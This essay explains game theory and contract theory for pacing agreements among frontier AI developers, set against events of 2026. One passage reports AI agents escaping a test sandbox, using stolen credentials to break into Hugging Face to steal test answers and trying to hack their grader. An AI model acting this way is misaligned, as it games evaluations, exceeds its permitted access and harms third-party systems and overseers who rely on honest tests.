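# Rigid coordination rules among AI developers: why they are adopted, how they become locked in, and whether they can be revised

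## AI developers' coordination problem and the common rules proposed in 2026

Frontier developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They compete for customers, investors and staff, and the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. In the summer and autumn of 2026, several of their chief executives and more than a thousand of their employees said publicly that capabilities might be advancing faster than anyone's ability to control the systems, and that no company could slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors. Many of them wanted the means for *pacing*, which is deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

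Controlling the pace of AI development across the industry requires rules that rival developers share. As with arms treaties and trade agreements, parties who distrust each other have to agree on terms in advance, find a way to monitor each other's compliance, and remain bound by the terms when circumstances change.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose either to hold back, say by spending extra months on safety work, or to race. The table below shows the possible results in the format used in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In each cell, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets. The numbers are only illustrative.

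**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Company A does better by racing, whatever company B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

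A model built in haste may harm the company that built it along with others, so a company that races alone might get 2 rather than 4, with the other payoffs unchanged.

**Assurance game**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A's best choice depends on B. If B holds back, A prefers to hold back too (3 against 2), and if B races, A prefers to race (1 against 0). Both companies holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on how confident each company is that the other will hold back. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1, so A holds back once *p* exceeds one half. If being left behind were worth −3 instead of 0, A would need to be more than 80% sure. Two companies can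 therefore both want restraint, both think the other probably wants it too, and race anyway. In the prisoner's dilemma, more confidence doesn't help, because the average payoff from racing is higher by exactly 1 at every value of *p*.

What a common rule has to do depends on which of these games developers are in. In an assurance game, it mainly has to supply information, and credible reports from inspectors that a rival is holding back may be enough, without fines. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by cheating even with proof that its rival is holding back, so the rule has to change the payoffs, either through a penalty or through the prospect that a developer that cheats now will lose the others' cooperation later.

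Journalists usually describe the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, for example, says that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables. They differ in what a company would do if it were certain that its rivals had slowed, and no one has yet been able to observe that.

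The answer depends on developers' beliefs and may well differ from company to company. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* summarises a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a two-player race with four quantities: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. For some values, both players race. For others, both would rather pause but fear being the only one to do so, which is the assurance game. For still others, the leader pauses while the laggard races. If the model is roughly right, a frightening accident could move developers from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game by raising their estimate of the harm from losing control.

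### Coordination rules, company policies and laws

A coordination rule is a limit or duty that several competing developers follow on the understanding that the others follow it too. This distinguishes it from a unilateral policy such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models and which Anthropic can amend without asking anyone. It also differs from a law, which binds companies that never agreed to it, carries penalties imposed by the state, and takes a legislature or an agency to change. A coordination rule may have no court to enforce it, but a company that changes its own commitment gives the others a reason to drop theirs.

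Developers have sometimes treated such rules as stopgaps. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), the companies said they intended their promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed something closer to a standing mechanism, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. In early September 2026, legislators published an appeal on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) calling on all frontier laboratories to jointly negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. They wanted the framework because they expected AI to move faster than government could, but they did not see it as a replacement for government action.

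### From the July incident to the November proposals

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research system, were taking a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. They found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to reach the open internet. Then they used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share code, in order to steal the test answers. Axios names Modal Labs as a second victim. The evaluation organisation METR published an investigation on 26 August. According to The New Indian Express, it found that the agents had sacrificed copies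 of themselves for the good of the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

The break-in hurt no one and did little economic damage. But Hugging Face had detected it, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. A developer that can miss what its own systems are doing for days cannot easily reassure its rivals about them.

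One week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The version reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* had 1,224 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and one policy expert who had talked to many of them told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Their request does not show whether they think they are in an assurance game, in which they would ask for a way to see what rivals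 are doing, or a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would also ask for penalties.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the July incident: he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, no better behaved but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in this order:

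1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

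Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Starting coordination among developers is harder, partly because antitrust law might forbid competitors to agree on a slowdown, as *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June. Amodei wanted regulation too, but he argued that companies should set voluntary standards in parallel because laws take time (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

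His rivals replied within hours, in posts that NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reproduces. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right." According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

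Altman and Musk promised less in their replies than the headlines suggested. Altman's only concrete commitment was about inspection, and he named no limit on speed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's main worry, recursive self-improvement, because it happens inside the laboratory. One of the two models in the July incident had never been on sale.

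### The White House Accord

President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" days after Amodei's essay, but on 29 September he signed a voluntary agreement with six companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, President Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos were among those who came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

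The Accord has four layers of control. A company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they uncover.

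Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, pointed out that the document says companies "should" implement the four layers and has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". The closing sentences express a somewhat stronger commitment. In the passages quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the signatories say they are committed to the controls whether or not a law requires them, and allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

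The Accord does not limit the speed of development. It also names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. The reports go to each company's own board, with no stated duty to share them with the other signatories. This is a serious gap for companies in an assurance game, because they need evidence about each other. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83*, the four commitments do not appear to go much beyond what the developers had already promised. The newsletter suggests that the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set standards might matter more. If common limits on pace ever come out of the Accord, they will most likely come from those meetings.

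Two months later, after a meeting with the six companies on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes softer wording for the fourth layer, saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

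Three days before that meeting, Amodei had moved from voluntary steps to legislation, setting out five principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The details of the first two principles come from HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile commentary.

1. **Risk assessment requirements.** Developers assess a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and not only before release.
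2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government may block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic had granted voluntarily becomes a duty for all frontier developers.
4. **A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.** Its main device is a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor.
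5. **Pacing the frontier.** The general aim of the September essay becomes an aim of the law.

In eleven weeks, embedded evaluators had gone from one company's policy, to a promise that its chief rival matched, to a proposed statute. Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Neither payoff table predicts that a company will slow down while its rivals continue, so the delay is modest evidence that at least one developer considers a short wait worthwhile in itself. However, six weeks is not long, and Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

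### Objections: China and the incumbents

The most common objection is that an American slowdown hands the lead to China, whose developers take part in none of these arrangements. Amodei partly shares this concern, which is one of his reasons for rejecting a pause, and he wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. ABC News quotes him arguing that, under a speed limit both countries accept, going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage.

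Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. In November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than six to twelve months. A delay of the length he wanted would use up that lead unless China also slowed or the chip restrictions held it back. The New Indian Express objects that the restrictions have the wrong target, because in the Leuven model a laggard stops sprinting when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese side called the plan, which combines restraint with containment, a "Cold War playbook". It also quotes the Global Times describing the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

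Other critics suspect that the leading companies are writing rules for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies his argument to pacing, contending that only large, established companies could bear the burden and that newcomers would fail. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, similarly complained in Freedom Bunker that incumbents with many lawyers would write the rules and "close the club behind them".

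Some of the proposals seem to favor established companies over newcomers, but others may not. Audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company about as much as a large one, so they burden newcomers most once the rules apply to them. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier holds back the leader most and gives every other company time to catch up.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks the more basic question of whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He grants that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he objects that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be reconciled. He makes this complaint most sharply in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors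 are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. In terms of the payoff tables, he assumes that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where monitoring without penalties achieves nothing. If they are in an assurance game, evaluators could still do some good without penalties.

Common rules of this kind might last too long or not long enough. A waiting period that suits the models of 2026 may become pointless or harmful once companies train models differently, and they might keep it anyway because none of them trusts the others enough to reopen the terms. On the other hand, an agreement that uses "should" and has no shared auditor or penalties could collapse the first time a signatory sees a chance to gain a decisive advantage. Whatever makes a rule hard to abandon also tends to make it hard to amend, so reducing one risk can increase the other.

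## Why competitors who distrust each other choose fixed rules

Most of the limits on AI development that people proposed in the autumn of 2026 set a fixed number of days or a fixed share of computing power. Such limits will inevitably fit some cases badly. A developer that has studied a new model thoroughly could perhaps start using it immediately, while one that has just caught its model deceiving testers ought to hold it back for much longer than usual. Companies that trusted each other could agree to wait as long as each model required, but companies that distrust each other have several reasons to prefer a fixed number.

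### Rigidity and discretion

*Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) describes two ways in which an agreement can be incomplete. It is *rigid* if it contains too few contingencies, so that the parties' duties do not depend enough on circumstances. It leaves *discretion* if it does not specify the duties in enough detail, so that the parties decide what to do. For example, "Wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research" is rigid, while "Wait as long as is prudent" leaves discretion. "Wait 60 days, or 120 if the model has deceived its testers" is less rigid than a flat 60 days but requires an extra clause. An agreement can be incomplete in both ways. The White House Accord calls for every signatory to have an external auditor whatever its models can do, which is rigid, but does not specify a testing method, which leaves discretion.

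In Battigalli and Maggi's model, the parties pay for every event or action that they describe in the contract, and they leave out whatever is not worth describing. A stripped-down version shows the trade-off. Suppose that a duty is worth *v*, and that a party left to itself would do the wrong thing and lose all of it. A standard requirement is usually right but turns out wrong with probability *q*. Describing one item costs *c*. The parties then lose:

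- *v* if the agreement is silent;
- *c* + *qv* if it sets a fixed duty;
- 2*c* if it sets a duty and also describes the condition that changes it.

With *c* = 1 and *q* = 10%, silence is best for duties worth less than about 1.1, a fixed duty is best for those worth between 1.1 and 10, and a conditional duty is best for those worth more. If *q* rises to 40%, a fixed duty is best only for those worth between 1.7 and 2.5, and at 50% that range disappears.

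The model assumes that a court can verify whether a clause's condition has been met. Rival AI developers have no such court, and an extra clause is of little use to them if they cannot tell when it applies. If they had one, the model implies that they should hardly ever use fixed rules, because the stakes are very high, circumstances change every few months, and companies of this size can afford as many clauses as they like.

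The proposed rules differ widely in how much judgement they need. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts them into three groups. Input limits restrict the resources, such as computing power, used to improve AI. Safety gates let development continue only after a developer has met a safety standard. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. He thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that companies could game them fairly easily. He would combine all three kinds in sequence.

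A safety gate adapts best to circumstances because it restricts a company only where there is danger, but somebody has to decide what is safe enough. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, ranks a well-run system of outside risk assessments above any limit on inputs such as computing power, but still recommends starting with input limits. The group expects AI companies to press assessors to find their models harmless. It also worries that a government official who disliked one company could fail it on a risk assessment. A limit on computing power, by contrast, applies to all frontier companies equally.

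Similarly, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify the risk reports Amodei wants the law to require in a way that makes them hard for a determined company to game. He adds that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another for real use. That is one critic's reading of Anthropic's conduct, but a company can indeed satisfy a loosely specified duty on paper.

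### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described asking people to choose heads or tails. They would win only if a partner they could not talk to made the same choice. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. Heads was no better than tails, but those who chose it expected their partners to expect it. Schelling called an obvious choice like this a focal point.

He thought the same thing happens when enemies limit a war without negotiating. Both sides can settle on using no poison gas, because "no gas" has only one meaning. If they tried to allow some gas, neither side could guess how much the other would accept, where, or against whom. A limit without conditions can therefore hold in cases where a more sensible limit with conditions would fail.

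*Schelling points in the AGI policy space* applies this to AI. "Shut it all down" can pass from person to person without changing its meaning. A shutdown that begins only on evidence of deception and power-seeking has several parts that each party can bend to suit itself. A compute threshold, which is a rule triggered when training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, invites the question of why that number and not another. (Such numbers also age: Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that rules tied to a model's characteristics may quickly become out of date.)

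AI development probably has no natural line like the one between gas and no gas. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still thought "pacing" was better than "pause". Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from AI models writing code to filter data, which they have done for years, to a model building its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He wants a principled line somewhere between these extremes, but the spectrum does not provide one.

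OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a line based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so that a lower figure is better. Developers would commit not to go below a common limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki named four difficulties himself:

- Figures from different companies are hard to compare.
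- Perplexity is remote from the evaluations that people can act on.
- It ignores progress made after pre-training, the first and largest phase of learning from text.
- No one knows how low it can go.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game a perplexity limit. For instance, a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that model would predict ordinary text poorly. They still consider the limit harder to game than a promise to write an adequate safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), because the limit at least involves a concrete number.

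An arbitrary number can become focal once people have used it for long enough. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is somewhat arbitrary, but drivers know what the sign means and how other drivers will interpret it. A waiting period could become focal in the same way, but none has yet. Within four months of the employees' open letter, the AI Futures Project had suggested nine months, Amodei had suggested 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic had adopted 14 days for itself. If there were an obvious number, these figures would probably have been closer together.

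Focal points also work less well when the parties have different interests. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich gave pairs of people choices with one conspicuous option. Partners usually coordinated on it when both stood to win the same amount, but often failed to coordinate when one would win slightly more than the other. Developers' interests differ because a waiting period holds back the leader most. A round number may help developers who already roughly agree on how to share the burden, but it is unlikely to produce that agreement.

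### Making violations visible

A fixed rule can also make cheating easier to see. One well-documented case is the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American cane sugar refiners that operated from the end of 1927 until 1936. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied notes from its weekly meetings in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001). The Institute did not fix prices or output. Each refiner set its own price, but had to announce it openly and sell to every customer on the announced terms.

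Refined sugar is much the same whoever makes it, so a refiner could win customers only by charging less. It could do this quietly by storing a buyer's sugar free, paying part of the freight, giving a quantity discount or overpaying a broker who passed the money on. The Institute standardised these terms one after another. Once every refiner sold on the same terms, a refiner that wanted to undercut the others had to lower its announced price, which they would see at once and could match. Secret price cuts became harder, and prices rose.

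Some quantity discounts were no doubt honest, because a large order can be cheaper to handle. The refiners gave those up too, because no one could tell an honest discount from a disguised price cut.

Fixed rules make it easier for developers to catch each other cheating. If the rule is "wait 60 days", an inspector only needs to know when training ended and when the company first used the model in research. If the rule is "wait as long as is prudent", an inspector could know both dates and still be unable to tell whether the company broke it. Clearer violations are more likely to be detected, and the chance of detection helps determine whether an agreement can survive without an enforcer.

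*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes something close to the refiners' standard terms. AI companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power among set categories, such as serving customers, safety research and capabilities research, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The companies would also limit the share that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year.

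A company under such a limit would be tempted to relabel its work, much as refiners disguised price cuts as free storage. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write definitions that withstand this. They want reasonable experts to agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is for improving AI. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss useful capabilities research, just as the refiners banned honest discounts along with dishonest ones. They note that the simplest definition that meets their tests counts everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, so that companies can still use the rest of their computing power for safety, but they would drop some of its exclusions if these proved too hard to judge.

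The Sugar Institute is weaker evidence for fixed rules than it may first appear, because its fixed terms depended on regular discussion and the refiners kept changing them. Genesove and Mullin found that the refiners used weekly meetings to interpret and adapt the agreement, explain innocent moves that others might misread, and work out whether someone had cheated. Some did cheat, and the others retaliated only mildly.

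AI developers may not be free to talk like that, because of the antitrust risk that Felstead raised. The Supreme Court ruled against the Sugar Institute in 1936, and *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that the existing exemptions for joint research would only partly protect pacing agreements. That risk gives developers another reason to prefer a simple number, which one company can announce and others can copy without a weekly meeting. But they would also lack the meetings that kept the refiners' rules workable.

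### Claims that no one can check

Suppose developers can see all of each other's conduct but not the circumstances that would justify it. Susan Athey, Kyle Bagwell and Chris Sanchirico analysed this problem in *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (2004). In their model, a few firms repeatedly sell the same product. Everyone sees the prices, but each firm's costs change from period to period and only that firm knows them.

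The firms in a cartel would earn most if the one with the lowest costs made the sale. But if the cartel lets a firm with low costs charge less and take the market, a firm with high costs will pretend that its costs are low. To discourage this, the cartel has to make low prices unattractive, for example by following them with a price war. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico found that in a wide range of cases the cartel loses more profit this way than it gains by letting the lowest-cost firm sell. In those cases, sufficiently patient firms do best by all charging the same fixed price, whatever their costs.

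The same reasoning applies to exemptions from a waiting period. Suppose two developers have agreed to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, and are considering exempting either one if it has finished its safety work. Only that company knows whether its work is finished. The numbers below are invented, and measure gains and losses compared with both companies waiting the full 60 days.

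Suppose safety work really is finished early in half of cases. A developer that skips the wait gains a head start worth 6, while its rival loses 4 in position. If the work is not finished, skipping the wait also creates a risk that carries an average loss of 3 for each company.

1. **Honest claims would help both.** A company that skips only when its work is finished gains 6 half the time. It loses 4 half the time, when its rival does the same. On average it is 1 better off than under the fixed wait.
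2. **Honesty does not pay.** A company with unfinished work gains 6 from its head start and loses 3 to the risk. It is 3 better off if it claims to be finished, whatever its rival does.
3. **When both always claim, both lose.** Each gains 6 or 3 from its own skipping, which averages 4.5. Each loses 4 or 7 from the other's, which averages 5.5. Both end up 1 worse off than if they had never allowed exemptions.
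4. **A fee can restore honesty but costs too much.** A fee of just over 3 would stop companies with unfinished work from claiming. Those with finished work would still pay it. But each company would pay about 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, to obtain a benefit worth 1.

| Rule | Average result for each company |
|---|---|
| Fixed wait, no exemptions | 0 |
| Exemption, all claims honest | +1 |
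| Exemption, no way to check claims | −1 |
| Exemption with a fee paid to an outsider | −0.5 |
| Exemption with the same fee paid to the rival | +1 |

Among the rules that do not rely on trust or payments between the companies, the fixed wait is best. Both companies accept it knowing the wait will be unnecessary half the time. The exemption fails because two-thirds of the head start comes at the rival's expense, so a company strongly wants the exemption even when it should not have one.

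The result therefore depends on how much developers gain at each other's expense. If the rival lost only 1 from an honest exemption instead of 4, the exemption with a fee would leave each company 1 better off than the fixed wait. A race favours rigid rules when most of the gain comes from overtaking a rival, but not when most of it comes from new products and discoveries.

If the fee goes to the rival, as in the table's last line, it still discourages false claims, but the two companies together lose nothing. *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001) showed that patient firms can do this without handing over money if the firm that gives way now gets more of the market later. A proposal from the AI Futures Project would work in much the same way. It would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research and publish the results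 and most of the code. A company that used this share for capabilities research would do all the work and give the benefit to its competitors, so it would have little reason to mislabel that research as safety research.

An outside evaluator who could tell whether safety work was finished would remove the need for both the fee and the fixed wait. The case for rigid rules is therefore strongest when inspection is poor, and a rule that makes sense in 2026 may make less sense once inspectors have better access.

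### Fewer quarrels over what a party is owed

A flexible agreement can cause trouble even when nobody lies. Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008 that people treat a contract as a guide to what they are entitled to. If the contract allows a range of outcomes, each side comes to expect an outcome close to the one it prefers. The disappointed side then does the job grudgingly, in ways the contract cannot prevent.

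Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested this in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011). Buyers chose between a fixed-price contract and a flexible one with a range of prices, and sellers competed for the contract. The seller's production cost was then drawn at random, with an 80% chance of being 20 and a 20% chance of being 80. The fixed price could not exceed 75, so no trade could take place under a fixed-price contract when the cost was 80. Under a flexible contract, the buyer picked a price from the range after seeing the cost, so trade was always possible.

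At the end, the seller chose the quality of the product. Normal quality was worth 140 to the buyer and low quality 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 more to produce, so a seller interested only in money would never choose it. When the production cost was low, sellers still chose low quality in about 6% of fixed-price contracts and 25% of flexible ones, even though buyers paid roughly 10 more on average under the flexible contracts. A fixed price of 41 seemed fair to most sellers, but when a buyer who could have paid far more offered 51, a quarter of sellers were annoyed enough to spend money on revenge. Buyers chose the fixed price about half the time, even though they lost some trades by doing so.

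AI developers would have plenty of room for this sort of grudging performance. Mowshowitz reports that the companies are letting evaluators in but haven't given them the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. This shows how much a company can hold back while formally cooperating, although grievance isn't the reason here. If an agency made one developer wait 60 days and another 90, the second could answer the evaluators' questions slowly and share as little as possible. It would have less to complain about if everyone waited the same 60 days.

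The sellers were playing for small sums, and a company with lawyers and shareholders may not act on resentment as they did. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder concluded that sellers accepted the fixed price because open competition had set it, whereas the figure of 60 to 90 days came from the chief executive of one of the competitors. A rival could resent that figure even if it applied equally to every company.

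### The waiting period

The waiting period that Amodei proposed for legislation is the clearest example so far of a fixed rule for AI development. Lifland (2026) quotes its terms in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future frontier models until the period ended. The period would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days" at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

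Anthropic's own version is shorter. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

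Both versions fix the number of days but leave much discretion over when the waiting period applies, because someone has to decide whether a model's capabilities are "significantly greater". A company that improved its model in many small steps could say that no single step was significant, and the waiting period would never begin. The legal version is less rigid because the agency can lengthen the period, though the wording Lifland quotes includes no power to shorten it.

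The rule measures the time between the end of training and the model's first use in capabilities research. It does not measure how much more capable the new model is, how dangerous it is, or whether anyone has learned anything about it during the wait. The company can also continue its research with the previous model. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Much of that help would continue during the waiting period.

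A waiting period of a fixed number of days slows development most when development is fastest, and nobody has to measure the speed. Suppose the wait is 60 days and a company finishes a new model every six months. Each model can still help build its successor for about four months. If the company finishes a new model every month, a model cannot help with the next one at all, and by the time it may start work the company has already finished two more. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage and notes that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to object, because they expect the rule to slow development very little. Parties can therefore agree on the rule even if they disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

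The likely effect is modest. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90-day period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to them throughout. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer period assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. If companies could exempt small improvements, the delay would be shorter.

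Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14 days, and that the company decides for itself what counts as exempt safety work. An evaluator inside the company could fairly easily check the dates by finding out when training ended and when researchers began to use the model. The exemption is harder to check and raises the same problem as "safety work is finished", because it depends on a claim about the purpose of research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities in ways that regulators will struggle to sort.

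Developers could drop the exemption and bar a new model from all AI research until the period ends. The AI Futures Project would do this if exceptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Inspectors would then need to establish only whether a model had worked on AI research, not why. But for 60 to 90 days, safety researchers could not use the company's most capable model for the work the delay is meant to make time for.

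## When an agreement holds although compliance is hard to see

A fixed rule makes a violation easier to recognise, but somebody still has to discover it. Without a court to punish violations, an agreement between developers also has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Inspection doesn't need to be perfect for this, but how good it has to be depends on how much a developer would gain by cheating, what it would lose if the agreement collapsed, and how long the race is likely to last.

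### How likely detection has to be

Suppose two developers have agreed to hold back. In each period, say a quarter, a developer earns *c* if it complies, *d* if it cheats while the other complies, and *p* once the agreement has collapsed and both are racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, *d* is greater than *c* and *c* is greater than *p*. (In an assurance game *d* is less than *c*, so a developer that trusts its rival needs no deterrent.)

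The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of earning 1 next period. The detection probability *q* is the chance that the other side discovers a violation in the period when it happens. If the other side discovers the violation, it abandons the agreement permanently, starting in the next period. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger.

A developer that always complies earns *c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − δ). A developer that cheats for one period earns *d* at once. After that, with probability *q*, it faces a collapsed agreement worth *p*/(1 − δ) from the next period. Otherwise the agreement continues and is worth *c*/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

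*c*/(1 − δ) ≥ *d* + δ[*q* × *p*/(1 − δ) + (1 − *q*) × *c*/(1 − δ)]

Multiplying by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

δ*q*(*c* − *p*) ≥ (1 − δ)(*d* − *c*)

and therefore

***q* ≥ (1 − δ)(*d* − *c*) / (δ(*c* − *p*))**

A developer that plans to keep cheating until someone catches it faces exactly the same condition.

With *c* = 3, *d* = 5 and *p* = 1, the condition reduces to *q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. If δ is 0.9, the probability of detection must be at least about 0.11, so an inspector can miss almost nine violations in ten and still deter them. If δ is 0.5, the inspector must catch every violation. The table also covers a smaller and a larger gain from cheating.

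| Discount factor | Detection needed if *d* = 4 | If *d* = 5 | If *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6% | 11% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 25% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 43% | impossible |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | impossible |

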